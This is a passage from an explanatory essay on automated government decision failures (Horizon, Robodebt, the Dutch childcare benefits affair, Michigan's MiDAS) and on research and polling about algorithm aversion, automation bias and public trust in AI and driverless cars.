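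The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025 (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025)), but nearly a year later it had proposed no law. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, therefore tried to add one to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first amendment, in February 2026, would have brought back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). This would be difficult because almost all evidence now passes through a computer, so prosecutors would have to vouch for every phone record and breath test. Her narrower March version would have removed the presumption but let a court accept computer evidence if it was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable, with rules of court to give the other side a fair chance to challenge it.

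The minister, Baroness Levitt, called the amendment "extremely important". Peers who had met her expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for more than a decade, welcomed that but said it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how a person accused on the basis of a computer's output would get access to the system. The bill became law as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. If the government did what the peers expected, the presumption survives, but defendants have better rules for contesting it.

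Levitt was more cautious about computers elsewhere in the same debate. She rejected a proposal to publish judges' sentencing remarks within 14 days, partly because current AI tools could not reliably remove details that identify victims. Staff would have to spend about 45 minutes checking each hour of transcript by hand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Most of the financial damage in the Dutch affair came from a harsh reading of the law and from how officials applied it. Officials also used a discriminatory risk-scoring model, and the affair is often described as a case of a racist algorithm.

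Dutch parents receive a benefit in advance to cover part of the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. A family with costs of €10,000 might receive €8,000 and have to pay €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500 of their share, a proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit to 80 per cent of €9,500, or €7,600, and they would have had to repay €400. The tax administration, which ran the scheme, demanded the whole €8,000 because it held that parents who had not paid the full cost were entitled to nothing. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019.

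From 2013, the model gave applications a risk score at an earlier stage, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials received no explanation of a high score, so they could not tell whether there was anything to look for.

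Invented figures help to separate the two. Suppose the model sends 1 per cent of Dutch parents and 3 per cent of foreign parents for a check, and everyone checked has the €500 gap described above. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the average loss is €80 for each Dutch parent and €240 for each foreign parent. Under the proportionate rule, the averages are €4 and €12. Removing citizenship from the model would end the difference between the groups but still ruin the families it selected. Changing the rule would cut the average loss in both groups by 95 per cent.

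Officials made things worse, often without using a model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency, without evidence against each family. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often only because the debt was large. Those parents lost the right to pay in instalments.

About 70,000 parents have applied for redress over the affair, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Many lost their homes or jobs. Authorities placed well over 1,000 of their children in care. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair itself had made this more likely, but many parents dispute that conclusion.

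The administration defended itself mainly by withholding information. Parents who asked what they had done wrong received incomplete files, as did the courts. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensating the families who had used the childminding agency. The administration's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, reached the same view in a memo, but her superiors set it aside. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, continued to pursue the matter, and from 2018 two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws forced the disclosure of documents.

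*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), reached similar conclusions in 2024 about Dutch fraud policy in general. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and those who lost more can apply for the rest. Assessing those larger claims has taken years, and many parents are still waiting.

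### A measured error rate in Michigan

None of these three inquiries could determine what share of the system's decisions had been wrong. Michigan came closer when it reviewed the decisions of MiDAS, a program that decided between October 2013 and August 2015 whether people on unemployment benefit had committed fraud. One of its methods, similar to Robodebt's, was to spread an employer's quarterly pay figure evenly over the weeks. The state's first review covered 22,427 findings of fraud that the program had made alone, and 93 per cent were wrong. In the full review of 40,195 such findings the figure was 85 per cent, as Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, although staff may also have received different kinds of cases, and an error rate of 44 per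 cent is still unacceptable. These percentages cover only accusations of fraud, and most claims that MiDAS handled led to no accusation. Claimants faced penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### Whether "computer error" is the right name

"Computer error" fits Horizon best, because its software really did miscalculate. It fits Robodebt badly. The program divided by 26 correctly every time.

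| | Software | Rule or law | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged incomes as its designers intended | Averaging did not comply with social security law | Officials left out legal advice and carried on after losing appeals |
| Horizon | Bugs created false shortfalls | Subpostmasters had to make good any shortfall; courts presumed that computers worked | The Post Office prosecuted people and denied known faults |
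| Dutch childcare benefits | A risk model used citizenship | A small gap in payment cost parents the whole benefit | Officials stopped payments to whole groups and withheld files |

With flawless software, Australia would have had the same unlawful debts, and the Dutch administration would still have ruined parents, though it would have chosen different ones, more fairly. Britain is the only one of the three countries where most of the harm would have been avoided, and even there people made the decisions to prosecute. If the Post Office had investigated shortfalls honestly, it could have used the same faulty program, corrected the accounts and sent nobody to prison. Its present chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged in a Post Office statement (2025) that many people "made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm.

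People arguably do not deserve all the blame, however. Averaging did limited damage while officials applied it by hand, because they had time for only some 20,000 reviews a year and usually asked for payslips. Automation removed both the limit on reviews and the requests for payslips. Computers also gave the accusations an authority that a clerk's handwritten sum would not have had. Some investigators may have shown automation bias. Experimenters can test for this directly, but it is hard to distinguish from self-interest when the investigator's employer collects the money.

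Nobody had foreseen the gap in the Therac-25's specification, but government lawyers had identified Robodebt's defect before the scheme began. Better testing would not have caught the defect, since testers would have checked the program against the unlawful rule and passed it. "Unlawful automation" would be a more accurate name for Robodebt, and "false accounting evidence" for Horizon. The name affects the remedy, because a government that believes it had a computer problem will replace the computer system.

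### What inquiries cannot count

Governments order inquiries when a system has harmed many people and the victims have managed to make themselves heard. They don't order them for systems that work correctly. The three cases, all from rich countries, therefore can't show how often government decision systems fail, and the rate could be high or very low. Estimating it would require a list of all such systems, including those that have attracted no attention, and an audit of a random sample of decisions from each.

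The inquiries also give little evidence of how often each system erred. Horizon handled millions of transactions a day, and most branches balanced most of the time. Even the figure of 14,000 successful claimants is not a count of errors, since one person may have had dozens of false shortfalls and another may have paid a small one and never claimed. Inquiries are much better at establishing how a failure happened, including who received which warning and what that person did next. All three found that somebody inside the organisation or its supplier knew of the fault years before the practice ended.

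### Effects on public trust

There is little evidence on whether these affairs damaged trust in government or in computers. The inquiries did not measure public trust before and after, and general surveys are hard to interpret because so much else was happening. In Australia, the Scanlon Foundation's annual survey recorded a steep rise in trust in the federal government between 2019 and 2020, the period in which Robodebt collapsed. The pandemic probably explains the rise. Statistics Netherlands found that Dutch trust in parliament fell steeply between 2020 and 2022. The benefits affair probably contributed, but lockdowns, a record-long cabinet formation and high inflation may have too, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Baroness Kidron's warning that the presumption about computers "creates distrust in the law" is plausible, but she offered no measurement.

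The Horizon inquiry commissioned a YouGov survey of serving subpostmasters in 2024, and more than half reported unexplained discrepancies in the previous year. They kept using Horizon every day, but a branch could not open without it, so their continued use does not show that they trusted it.

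## Experiments on how people react when a machine errs

People in an experiment can be free to reject a machine, whereas subpostmasters had to use Horizon. Experimenters randomly assign some participants to see a machine's mistakes and others to see nothing, then ask everyone whether a machine or a person should make the forecasts that determine their pay. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from what they saw.

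### Watching a statistical model miss

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported the best-known of these experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the paper that gave the tendency its name. In the first study, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict the percentile at which the applicant had later ranked among classmates. The applicants and their results were real. A statistical model built on data from hundreds of past students also predicted each applicant's rank from the same facts.

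1. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, one made its own forecasts, and one did both. All three learned the true result after each applicant. The fourth group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1, and the choice applied to all ten.
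3. Everyone made the ten forecasts anyway, so that the researchers could work out what each choice would have earned.

The counts behind this table come from *An example data analysis*, which reproduced the study's results from the original data.

| What participants saw first | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 65% |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 90 | 63% |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 90 | 26% |
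| Both | 90 | 23% |

Seeing the model's mistakes cut the share of participants who chose it over their own forecasts from 64 to 24 per cent, while seeing their own mistakes hardly affected their choice. Yet the model forecast better and would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts.

Study 3b repeated the test online with 1,036 people and a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw ten practice forecasts, then chose whether to use the model's forecast or their own for a single paid round. The model's advantage was much larger here, with an average error of 4.3 places compared with 8.3 for participants. People who had seen both perform were again less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, but the published test result implies a gap of only about 15 percentage points,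 compared with 41 in Study 1. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this large study partly because some of their earlier studies had given weaker results and they wanted to rule out chance.

Pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Study 4 had 354 people choose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part in Study 1, and those who had seen the model err still avoided it. They were, however, more willing to choose the model over a stranger than people in Study 1 had been to choose it over themselves.

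### Whether the reaction is a mistake

The paper's subtitle says that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms. Whether they do so erroneously depends on whether one looks at their beliefs or their choices.

Participants' beliefs about the model became more accurate after they saw its results. In Study 1, the model came within 5 percentiles about 18 per cent of the time, based on its earnings of $1.78 from ten forecasts. Participants who had seen no results estimated 47 per cent, those who had seen only the model's results estimated 28 per cent, and those who had seen both the model's and human results estimated 37 per cent. In Study 3b, participants who had not seen the model's results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly. Those who had seen them expected about 15, and the true number was 6. Most participants therefore trusted the model far too much at first, and were right to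 lose some of that trust when they saw the results.

The model in Study 1 was not very good. If students are spread evenly over the percentiles, somebody who guesses 50 every time will be off by 25 percentile points on average. The model was off by 22 and the participants by 27. The participants were right to think less of the model, but many of them didn't notice that their own predictions were worse.

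Of the people who had seen both sets of forecasts, 77 per cent bet on their own rather than the model's. Their choices are harder to defend because they believed, on average, that the model came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 5 percentage points more often than they did. The true difference was 4 points, so as a group they had judged the comparison about right.

Over the 15 practice forecasts, the model beat 61 of the 90 participants in that group. The published test results imply that 19 of those 61 chose the model, compared with only 2 of the other 29. The remaining 42 of the 61 bet on their own forecasts even though the model had just beaten them. The 29 had some reason to back themselves, although 15 forecasts are a small sample compared with the hundreds of students whose data went into the model.

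Participants may have expected to improve with practice. In the later studies, they rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. But the paid round gave them no feedback, and the average human error barely changed, from 26.7 percentiles in practice to 26.6 in the paid round. Some participants may also have enjoyed making their own forecasts and thought that was worth 40 cents. Study 1 can't rule this out, but enjoyment would not explain why people in Study 4 preferred a stranger's forecasts.

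### When one error should count for more against a machine

It can be rational to lose trust in a machine faster than in a person. Suppose an office can give a claim to a program or to a clerk, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. A sound program almost never makes a mistake, while a faulty one applies a wrong rule to half of all claims. A sound clerk makes occasional slips, and a poorly trained one makes more. (All the figures are invented.)

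| | Program | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if sound | 1% | 10% |
| Error rate if not sound | 50% | 30% |
| Expected error rate at the start | 5.9% | 12% |
| Chance of being sound after one error | 15% | 75% |
| Expected error rate after one error | 43% | 15% |

The fourth row uses Bayes' rule to compare the two ways an error could arise. The chance that the program is sound and makes an error is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The chance that it is faulty and makes one is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Given an error, the chance that the program is sound is therefore 0.009/0.059, or 15 per cent. For the clerk, the same calculation gives 0.09/0.12, or 75 per cent.

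In this example, an office chooses between a program and a clerk to process claims, and the program is the better choice at first. If the office then sees one mistake from each, the clerk becomes the better choice, because a faulty program repeats its error on every similar claim. An office that knows this can switch to the clerk without being prejudiced against machines.

The argument is a weak defence of the participants who saw the model outperform the human. It works only if a sound machine hardly ever errs, and nobody in Study 1 expected that. Even people who had seen no results thought the model would miss the 5-percentile margin more than half the time, so a miss was poor evidence of a fault. Those who saw the model outperform the human also had 15 results from each forecaster instead of one. If a program gets 3 of 15 claims wrong and a clerk gets 5 wrong, someone who initially thought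 every error rate equally likely would now expect error rates of 24 and 35 per cent, and would choose the program.

People who saw only the model's results had a better excuse for thinking they could beat it. They had repeatedly watched it miss by a wide margin and had no results of their own to compare. They guessed that they would come within 5 percentiles 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the model. They were wrong, but nothing they had seen contradicted their guess.

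### People who prefer the machine

Many people favour the machine before they see it make any errors. Nearly two-thirds of the participants in Study 1 who had not seen the model's results chose the model. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers often cite Dietvorst's paper as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, which the paper did not find.

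Their own experiments varied only the label on the advice. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound below his true weight, and then guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

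Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice. If the advice is 163 pounds, somebody who changes their guess from 143 to 153 has moved half the distance, which gives the advice a weight of 50 per cent. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30 per cent when it was labelled as coming from other people. The difference was similar when participants predicted the rank of songs in the charts (37 and 21 per cent) and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (38 and 26 per cent). In another experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose the algorithm over another participant as their adviser.

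Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment and offered a prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's advice, but participants gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more.

The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

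The two sets of experiments are mostly compatible, because participants in Logg's had not seen the algorithm fail before they used its advice. The "algorithm" label also helped them, because they were giving good advice too little weight. But they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, so a favourable view of it was no better calibrated than an unfavourable one, and the label might have drawn them just as strongly towards bad advice.

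The size of the errors matters too. In the two experiments summarised in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), people chose between an AI and a human forecaster, and the aversion disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller or the human's became larger. The aversion appeared when the AI's error was larger than the one people expected from a human, not simply when the AI did worse than they had expected of it. On this evidence, people compare the machine with a human standard, but they may set that standard too high. Dietvorst's studies fit this pattern. The gap was 41 points where participants made about 20 per cent more error than the model, and 15 points where they made over 90 per cent more. But the two studies also differed in their participants, task and pay, so the model's larger advantage may not be the reason for the smaller gap.

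### Averages over hundreds of results

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, appeared in 2025. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of d = −0.21, a slight preference for humans over AI.

The measure d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If people rate their trust on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is 1.2 points, d = −0.21 means that they rate the AI a quarter of a point lower than the human. At that d, if one person rates a human and another rates an AI, the human gets the higher rating about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. By the usual conversion for yes-or-no choices, the fall from 64 to 24 per cent in Dietvorst's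 Study 1 is a d of about −0.9. The average reluctance to use AI is therefore much smaller than the effect of seeing that model make errors.

Effects also vary widely around the average. The usual calculation gives a plausible range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the effect in a new study. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people favour the AI in about a third of settings. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest resistance in areas such as transport and public safety, and less in business and management. Resistance has weakened over time, and for judgements of competence and performance it was close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies.

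Qin and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), use 442 results from 163 studies to explain the variation by two beliefs. People favour AI if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to the individual. When both conditions held, d was 0.27; otherwise it was −0.50. In the comparison of two random people, the AI would get the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time in the favourable cases, and the human about 64 per cent in the others. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the studies covered 93 kinds of decision, including whether people would accept AI in cancer diagnosis. A patient may believe that a program reads scans better than her doctor and still refuse it because she thinks her case is unusual.

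The meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted most negatively to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found that people responded more warmly to such robots than to software. The meta-analyses may have drawn on different kinds of study, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on either finding. Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation of AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

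Neither average measures whether people's trust matches the machine's accuracy. Preferring a human is algorithm aversion only if the algorithm performs at least as well as the human, because a person who avoids a poor system has judged it correctly. To identify aversion, researchers need to know how accurate both the machine and the human are, as Dietvorst and colleagues did.

### Following a machine that is wrong

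Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow a machine's output, or rely on its lack of an alert, when other available information shows it to be wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Their participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others without one.

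People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, which Skitka and colleagues call errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's recommendation even though it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. Lack of evidence can't explain either kind of error, because they had the correct information in front of them.

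*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a more recent trial, in which doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored more than ten percentage points lower than the others, although all had been trained to use AI. The others had sound advice rather than none, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial was also small, with a few dozen doctors.

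An aid can improve results overall even when it causes automation bias. In another invented example, a nurse working alone notices 90 of 100 alarming changes in her patients. A monitor detects 94, and because she relies on it, she notices only three of the six it misses. Together they catch 97, so her patients are safer even though she has become worse at noticing what the monitor misses. If she would have caught 99 without the monitor, her patients are less safe with it. An experiment that reports only how people behave when the aid fails can't distinguish these two cases.

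People can show both aversion and automation bias because the two arise under different conditions. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer within seconds of every forecast and then had to choose one forecaster or the other. People who monitor instruments have to look for the machine's errors themselves, and the effort of each check is nearly always wasted. People probably tend to trust a machine too little when its errors are visible and too much when they are hidden. Some officials' faith in Horizon may fit the second pattern. But in a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

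### Remedies, and whether they improve calibration

Most proposed remedies aim to make people use algorithms more. To find out whether a remedy improves calibration, an experimenter would have to test it on both a good system and a bad one. Suppose 40 per cent of people rely on each system beforehand. A remedy that raises both figures to 70 per cent has only increased trust, whereas one that improves calibration might raise reliance on the good system to 70 per cent and lower reliance on the bad one to 20 per cent.

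One remedy is to let people adjust the machine's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict 20 pupils' percentiles in a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. When people could not change a statistical model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose to use them, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of the 20. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. People who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate and earned more than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

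The gain depended on the model being better than the people. In a later experiment, the amount of adjustment allowed did not affect how many people chose the model. In another, people who could adjust the model did not lose confidence in it when it made mistakes. Both results suggest that participants responded to having some control, which is not evidence of a system's accuracy. A company could probably win acceptance for a poor system in the same way. Letting people adjust a system therefore makes them rely on it more, but this improves decisions only if someone has already established that the system deserves that reliance. The limit on adjustments also matters, because people who could change the forecasts freely did worse in the long run than people who could change them only a little.

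Another approach is to show that the system learns. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, first confirmed that people trust an algorithm less than a human with the same record. When a psychologist and an algorithm had each assessed personality traits correctly 80 per cent of the time, people rated their trust in the psychologist at 4.99 out of 7 and in the algorithm at 4.62. They also thought the algorithm was much less able to learn from its mistakes.

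In the next study, with 400 people, some participants read only that 80 per cent of the assessments had been correct. Others read that the figure was 60 per cent for the first three months, 70 per cent for the first six and 80 per cent for the first year. The longer description raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, about the same as trust in the psychologist, which was 4.96 or 4.97 under either description.

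Reich and colleagues treat the two records as equal performance, which would make the extra trust an effect of how the records were presented. But the percentages can also be read as running totals. If the workload was steady, an algorithm that was right 70 per cent of the time over the first six months and 80 per cent over the whole year must have been right 90 per cent of the time in the second half. A participant who worked this out had good reason to trust it more. The experiment can't show which way participants read the percentages. It also didn't include an algorithm whose record was getting worse, which would have shown whether trust also falls when it should.

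Evidence that a system learns helps people calibrate their trust in it if the system is improving and will continue to. Many systems do not change between software updates, and a description that made one of them sound as if it learns would raise trust without improving calibration.

Developers can also disclose a system's limits. Everyone in the adjustment experiment was told beforehand that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and only 32 per cent of those who could not adjust it chose it. In Study 1 of the earlier paper, where nobody received such a figure, 65 per cent of the people without experience chose the model. The tasks were different, so this is weak evidence that a stated error rate puts people off in much the same way as watching the errors does.

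Disclosure should at least correct the inflated expectations that participants brought to Study 1. It may not lead to better choices, because a person who learns that a model misses by an average of 17.5 percentiles still does not know how far off she would be herself. Publishing the human error rate beside the machine's would let her compare the two, but an average does not show which answers are wrong. To decide how much to trust each answer, and to resist automation bias, she would also need a system whose confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

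Of these remedies, disclosure seems most likely to improve calibration, because it gives people information about reliability and can lower trust as well as raise it. However, these experiments provide the least direct evidence for it. Adjustment affects use the most, but its effect is the least related to whether the system is reliable enough to justify that use.

### What short, low-stakes tasks cannot show

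Choosing the worse forecaster cost the average participant 40 cents in Study 1 and 20 cents in Study 3b. The experiments don't show whether larger stakes would make people compare the records more carefully or make them want a human who can answer for a mistake. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, which suggests that laboratory experiments overstate resistance to AI, but their finding concerns attitudes to AI in general rather than reactions to its errors.

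The tasks were also brief. Dietvorst's laboratory study took about 20 minutes, and participants chose once, with no chance to change their minds. A driver who switches off a lane-keeping system after a fright can try it again next week, but researchers can't tell from a single choice whether her trust would recover or how many uneventful trips that would take. Fifteen practice forecasts also can't reproduce the experience of the Therac-25's operators, who saw hundreds of harmless faults before a lethal one. Rare, severe errors seldom occur in such a short series, and an experimenter can't ethically let one injure somebody.

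The participants in these experiments used a model's forecasts about strangers, and they could reject the model without giving a reason or facing a supervisor. A caseworker may have to justify every departure from a program's recommendation, which gives her a motive to follow it whether or not she trusts it. A claimant usually can't choose who or what decides her claim. She may also see only the decision in her own case and have no way of knowing how often the program is right about other people.

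## Surveys of trust in machines, including machines that govern

Experiments can show how people respond to a particular error, but polls are needed to estimate how many people in a country trust the machines around them. Those estimates depend on people's answers meaning what they seem to mean. With AI this is often doubtful, because many people who say they don't trust it also say they use it.

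### Using AI without trusting it

In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51 per cent of American adults said they used AI tools for research, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. Only 21 per cent trusted information from AI most of the time or almost always, while 76 per cent trusted it sometimes or hardly ever. The Decoder reported the poll in *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, but the trust figures had hardly changed in a year. The share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

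Most people who use AI for research don't trust it. While 51 per cent of respondents use AI for research, only 21 per cent trust it most of the time. Even if everyone in the second group also used AI for research, that would leave 30 percentage points, or 59 per cent of the users, without that level of trust, and the true share could be higher.

The poll doesn't show why people who distrust AI use it anyway. One student may ask a chatbot to find articles and then read them herself. Another may have the same doubts but copy the chatbot's summary without reading it because the essay is due. Both would count as users with low trust, though only the first student's caution protects her from many errors. To tell them apart, a pollster would need to ask how often they check the answers and how much an error would harm them.

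Quinnipiac also asked who should evaluate a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone, 14 per cent would rely on a human alone and 81 per cent wanted both. Choosing a human alone is a clear case of algorithm aversion, but wanting both is not, because a doctor may catch some of the machine's errors if she doesn't simply defer to it.

Some of the distrust concerns the companies rather than the software, so more accurate software would not remove it. Only 5 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought the organisations developing AI represented their interests. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes distrust of technology executives in surveys on both sides of the Atlantic.

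### Driverless cars

In February 2026, 5 per cent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In the same survey, 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and 23 per cent said they would be at least somewhat comfortable. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) puts the share who had ridden in one at 7 per cent and the share comfortable riding alone at 25 per cent. The two surveys questioned about 13,700 people between them, and it is reassuring that their results on comfort are similar even though they used different scales.

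Most people also think driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adult citizens, 65 per cent thought it was currently safer to ride with an average person driving, and 7 per cent thought a driverless car was safer. 72 per cent preferred their own driving to a driverless car's. Waymo reports an injury crash rate on city streets less than a fifth that of human drivers, so respondents who had Waymo in mind probably trusted it too little. But YouGov did not name a company in the question, and no other operator has published a comparable record.

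More people are willing to ride in a driverless car than think it is as safe as a car with an average driver. In the same survey, 36 per cent had ridden in one or would definitely or probably want to, but only 19 per cent thought it was at least that safe. So at least 17 per cent were willing without believing it was as safe, though some may have been unsure. Convenience probably explains part of this. When YouGov asked about the advantages over an ordinary taxi, 45 per cent chose not having to tip, 40 per cent chose availability at all hours and 17 per cent chose fewer accidents.

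The purpose of the trip also affects people's answers. J.D. Power, a consumer research company, found that 54 per cent of respondents had high trust in self-driving vehicles for tasks such as collecting food, but only 31 per cent did for transporting children. A crash is no more likely with a child on board, but the harm would be far worse. A single figure for trust in driverless cars therefore depends partly on which trip people imagine.

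### Why opinion and willingness can move apart

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year while their willingness to consider using it rose. The same people may have come to like the company less but find its service more useful. Another possibility is that the two changes happened in different groups, with residents of newly served cities starting to consider the service while people elsewhere mostly read about its recalls.

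An invented example shows how the second explanation would work. Suppose 10 per cent of people live where Waymo has just opened, and the share of them who would consider using it rises from 10 to 40 per cent. That adds 3 points to the national figure. If one in ten people elsewhere stops liking the company, the share of the country with a good impression of it falls by 9 points. National averages would then show willingness rising and liking falling, although no individual had changed in both ways. To find out which explanation is right, YouGov would need to follow the same people over time and know where they live.

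A trend over several months can't be attributed to a particular crash. To measure a crash's effect, pollsters would need to question the same people shortly before and after it. They would also need to compare a city where the crash dominated the news with one where it didn't, because a recall in the same week could also explain a change in trust. They would then need to question people again some months later, because a brief fall in trust matters less than a lasting one.

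Pew found that 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. The ride may have reassured them, or they may have taken it because they were already comfortable. Prior comfort could explain the whole difference only if comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride. That is possible, since people choose whether to ride, but it seems more likely that riding also reassured some of them. An experimenter could test this by offering free rides to people chosen at random.

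Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control of the car if something went wrong. The same proportion thought that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, so respondents wanted some control over the service as well as the car. In the forecasting experiments, people also accepted a model more readily when they could adjust it.

### The poll about parliamentary seats

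People polled about machines in government are judging something they have never used. In the best-known poll, researchers at IE University in Spain questioned 2,769 Europeans and found that 51 per cent supported "reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm", in the words of The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021).

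The article's title greatly overstates that result, because the proposal was to give an algorithm some seats in parliament, not to replace the government. The 51 per cent doesn't establish a majority either, because the margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2 points even with perfectly random sampling. Support also varied widely between countries. In Spain 66 per cent were in favour, while in the United Kingdom 69 per cent were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

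The question also combines two proposals, so a Spaniard who thinks parliament has too many members but has no interest in algorithms can support a smaller parliament only by accepting the algorithm too. König (2022) raised this objection in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* and added that some people may have agreed out of discontent with politics. The poll would have been more informative if it had also offered a smaller parliament without an algorithm.

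König's own survey of 1,115 people in Germany shows how much the answers depend on the question. He asked people to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine office work, through advice to ministries and members of parliament, to taking politicians' decisions and standing for election. Only routine office work scored above the midpoint on average, and support generally fell as the AI gained authority. About 10 per cent of people rated the most far-reaching uses at or above the midpoint. König reports that about 45 per cent of Germans had approved of the proposal in the IE poll. The two surveys used different scales and samples, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

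### AI that advises and AI that decides

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports surveys conducted in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024. People rated their support for two uses of AI in politics, giving advice and making decisions, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

| Wording of the item | Average in the UK (990 people) | Average in Japan (2,117 people) |
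|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, so people in both countries were doubtful even about AI advice. British people distinguished more sharply between advice and decisions. Almost half rejected AI advice outright, and nearly four in five rejected AI decisions outright. In Japan the two averages differ by only about a quarter of a point.

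British graduates were more favourable than other people to AI that advises, but less favourable to AI that decides once Pickering and colleagues allowed for general attitudes to AI. A single question about "AI in politics" would have missed this difference. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, since "taking decisions for politicians" could mean replacing them or doing work they have delegated and could take back. The word "robots" may also have made the idea sound stranger than "software" would have.

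Pickering and colleagues left out anyone who had not answered every question needed for the analysis, which removed a quarter of the British sample and almost a fifth of the Japanese one. Many of those people may have had no opinion. The averages therefore describe people with a view, and the public as a whole is probably less decided.

### An experiment on tax, welfare and bail

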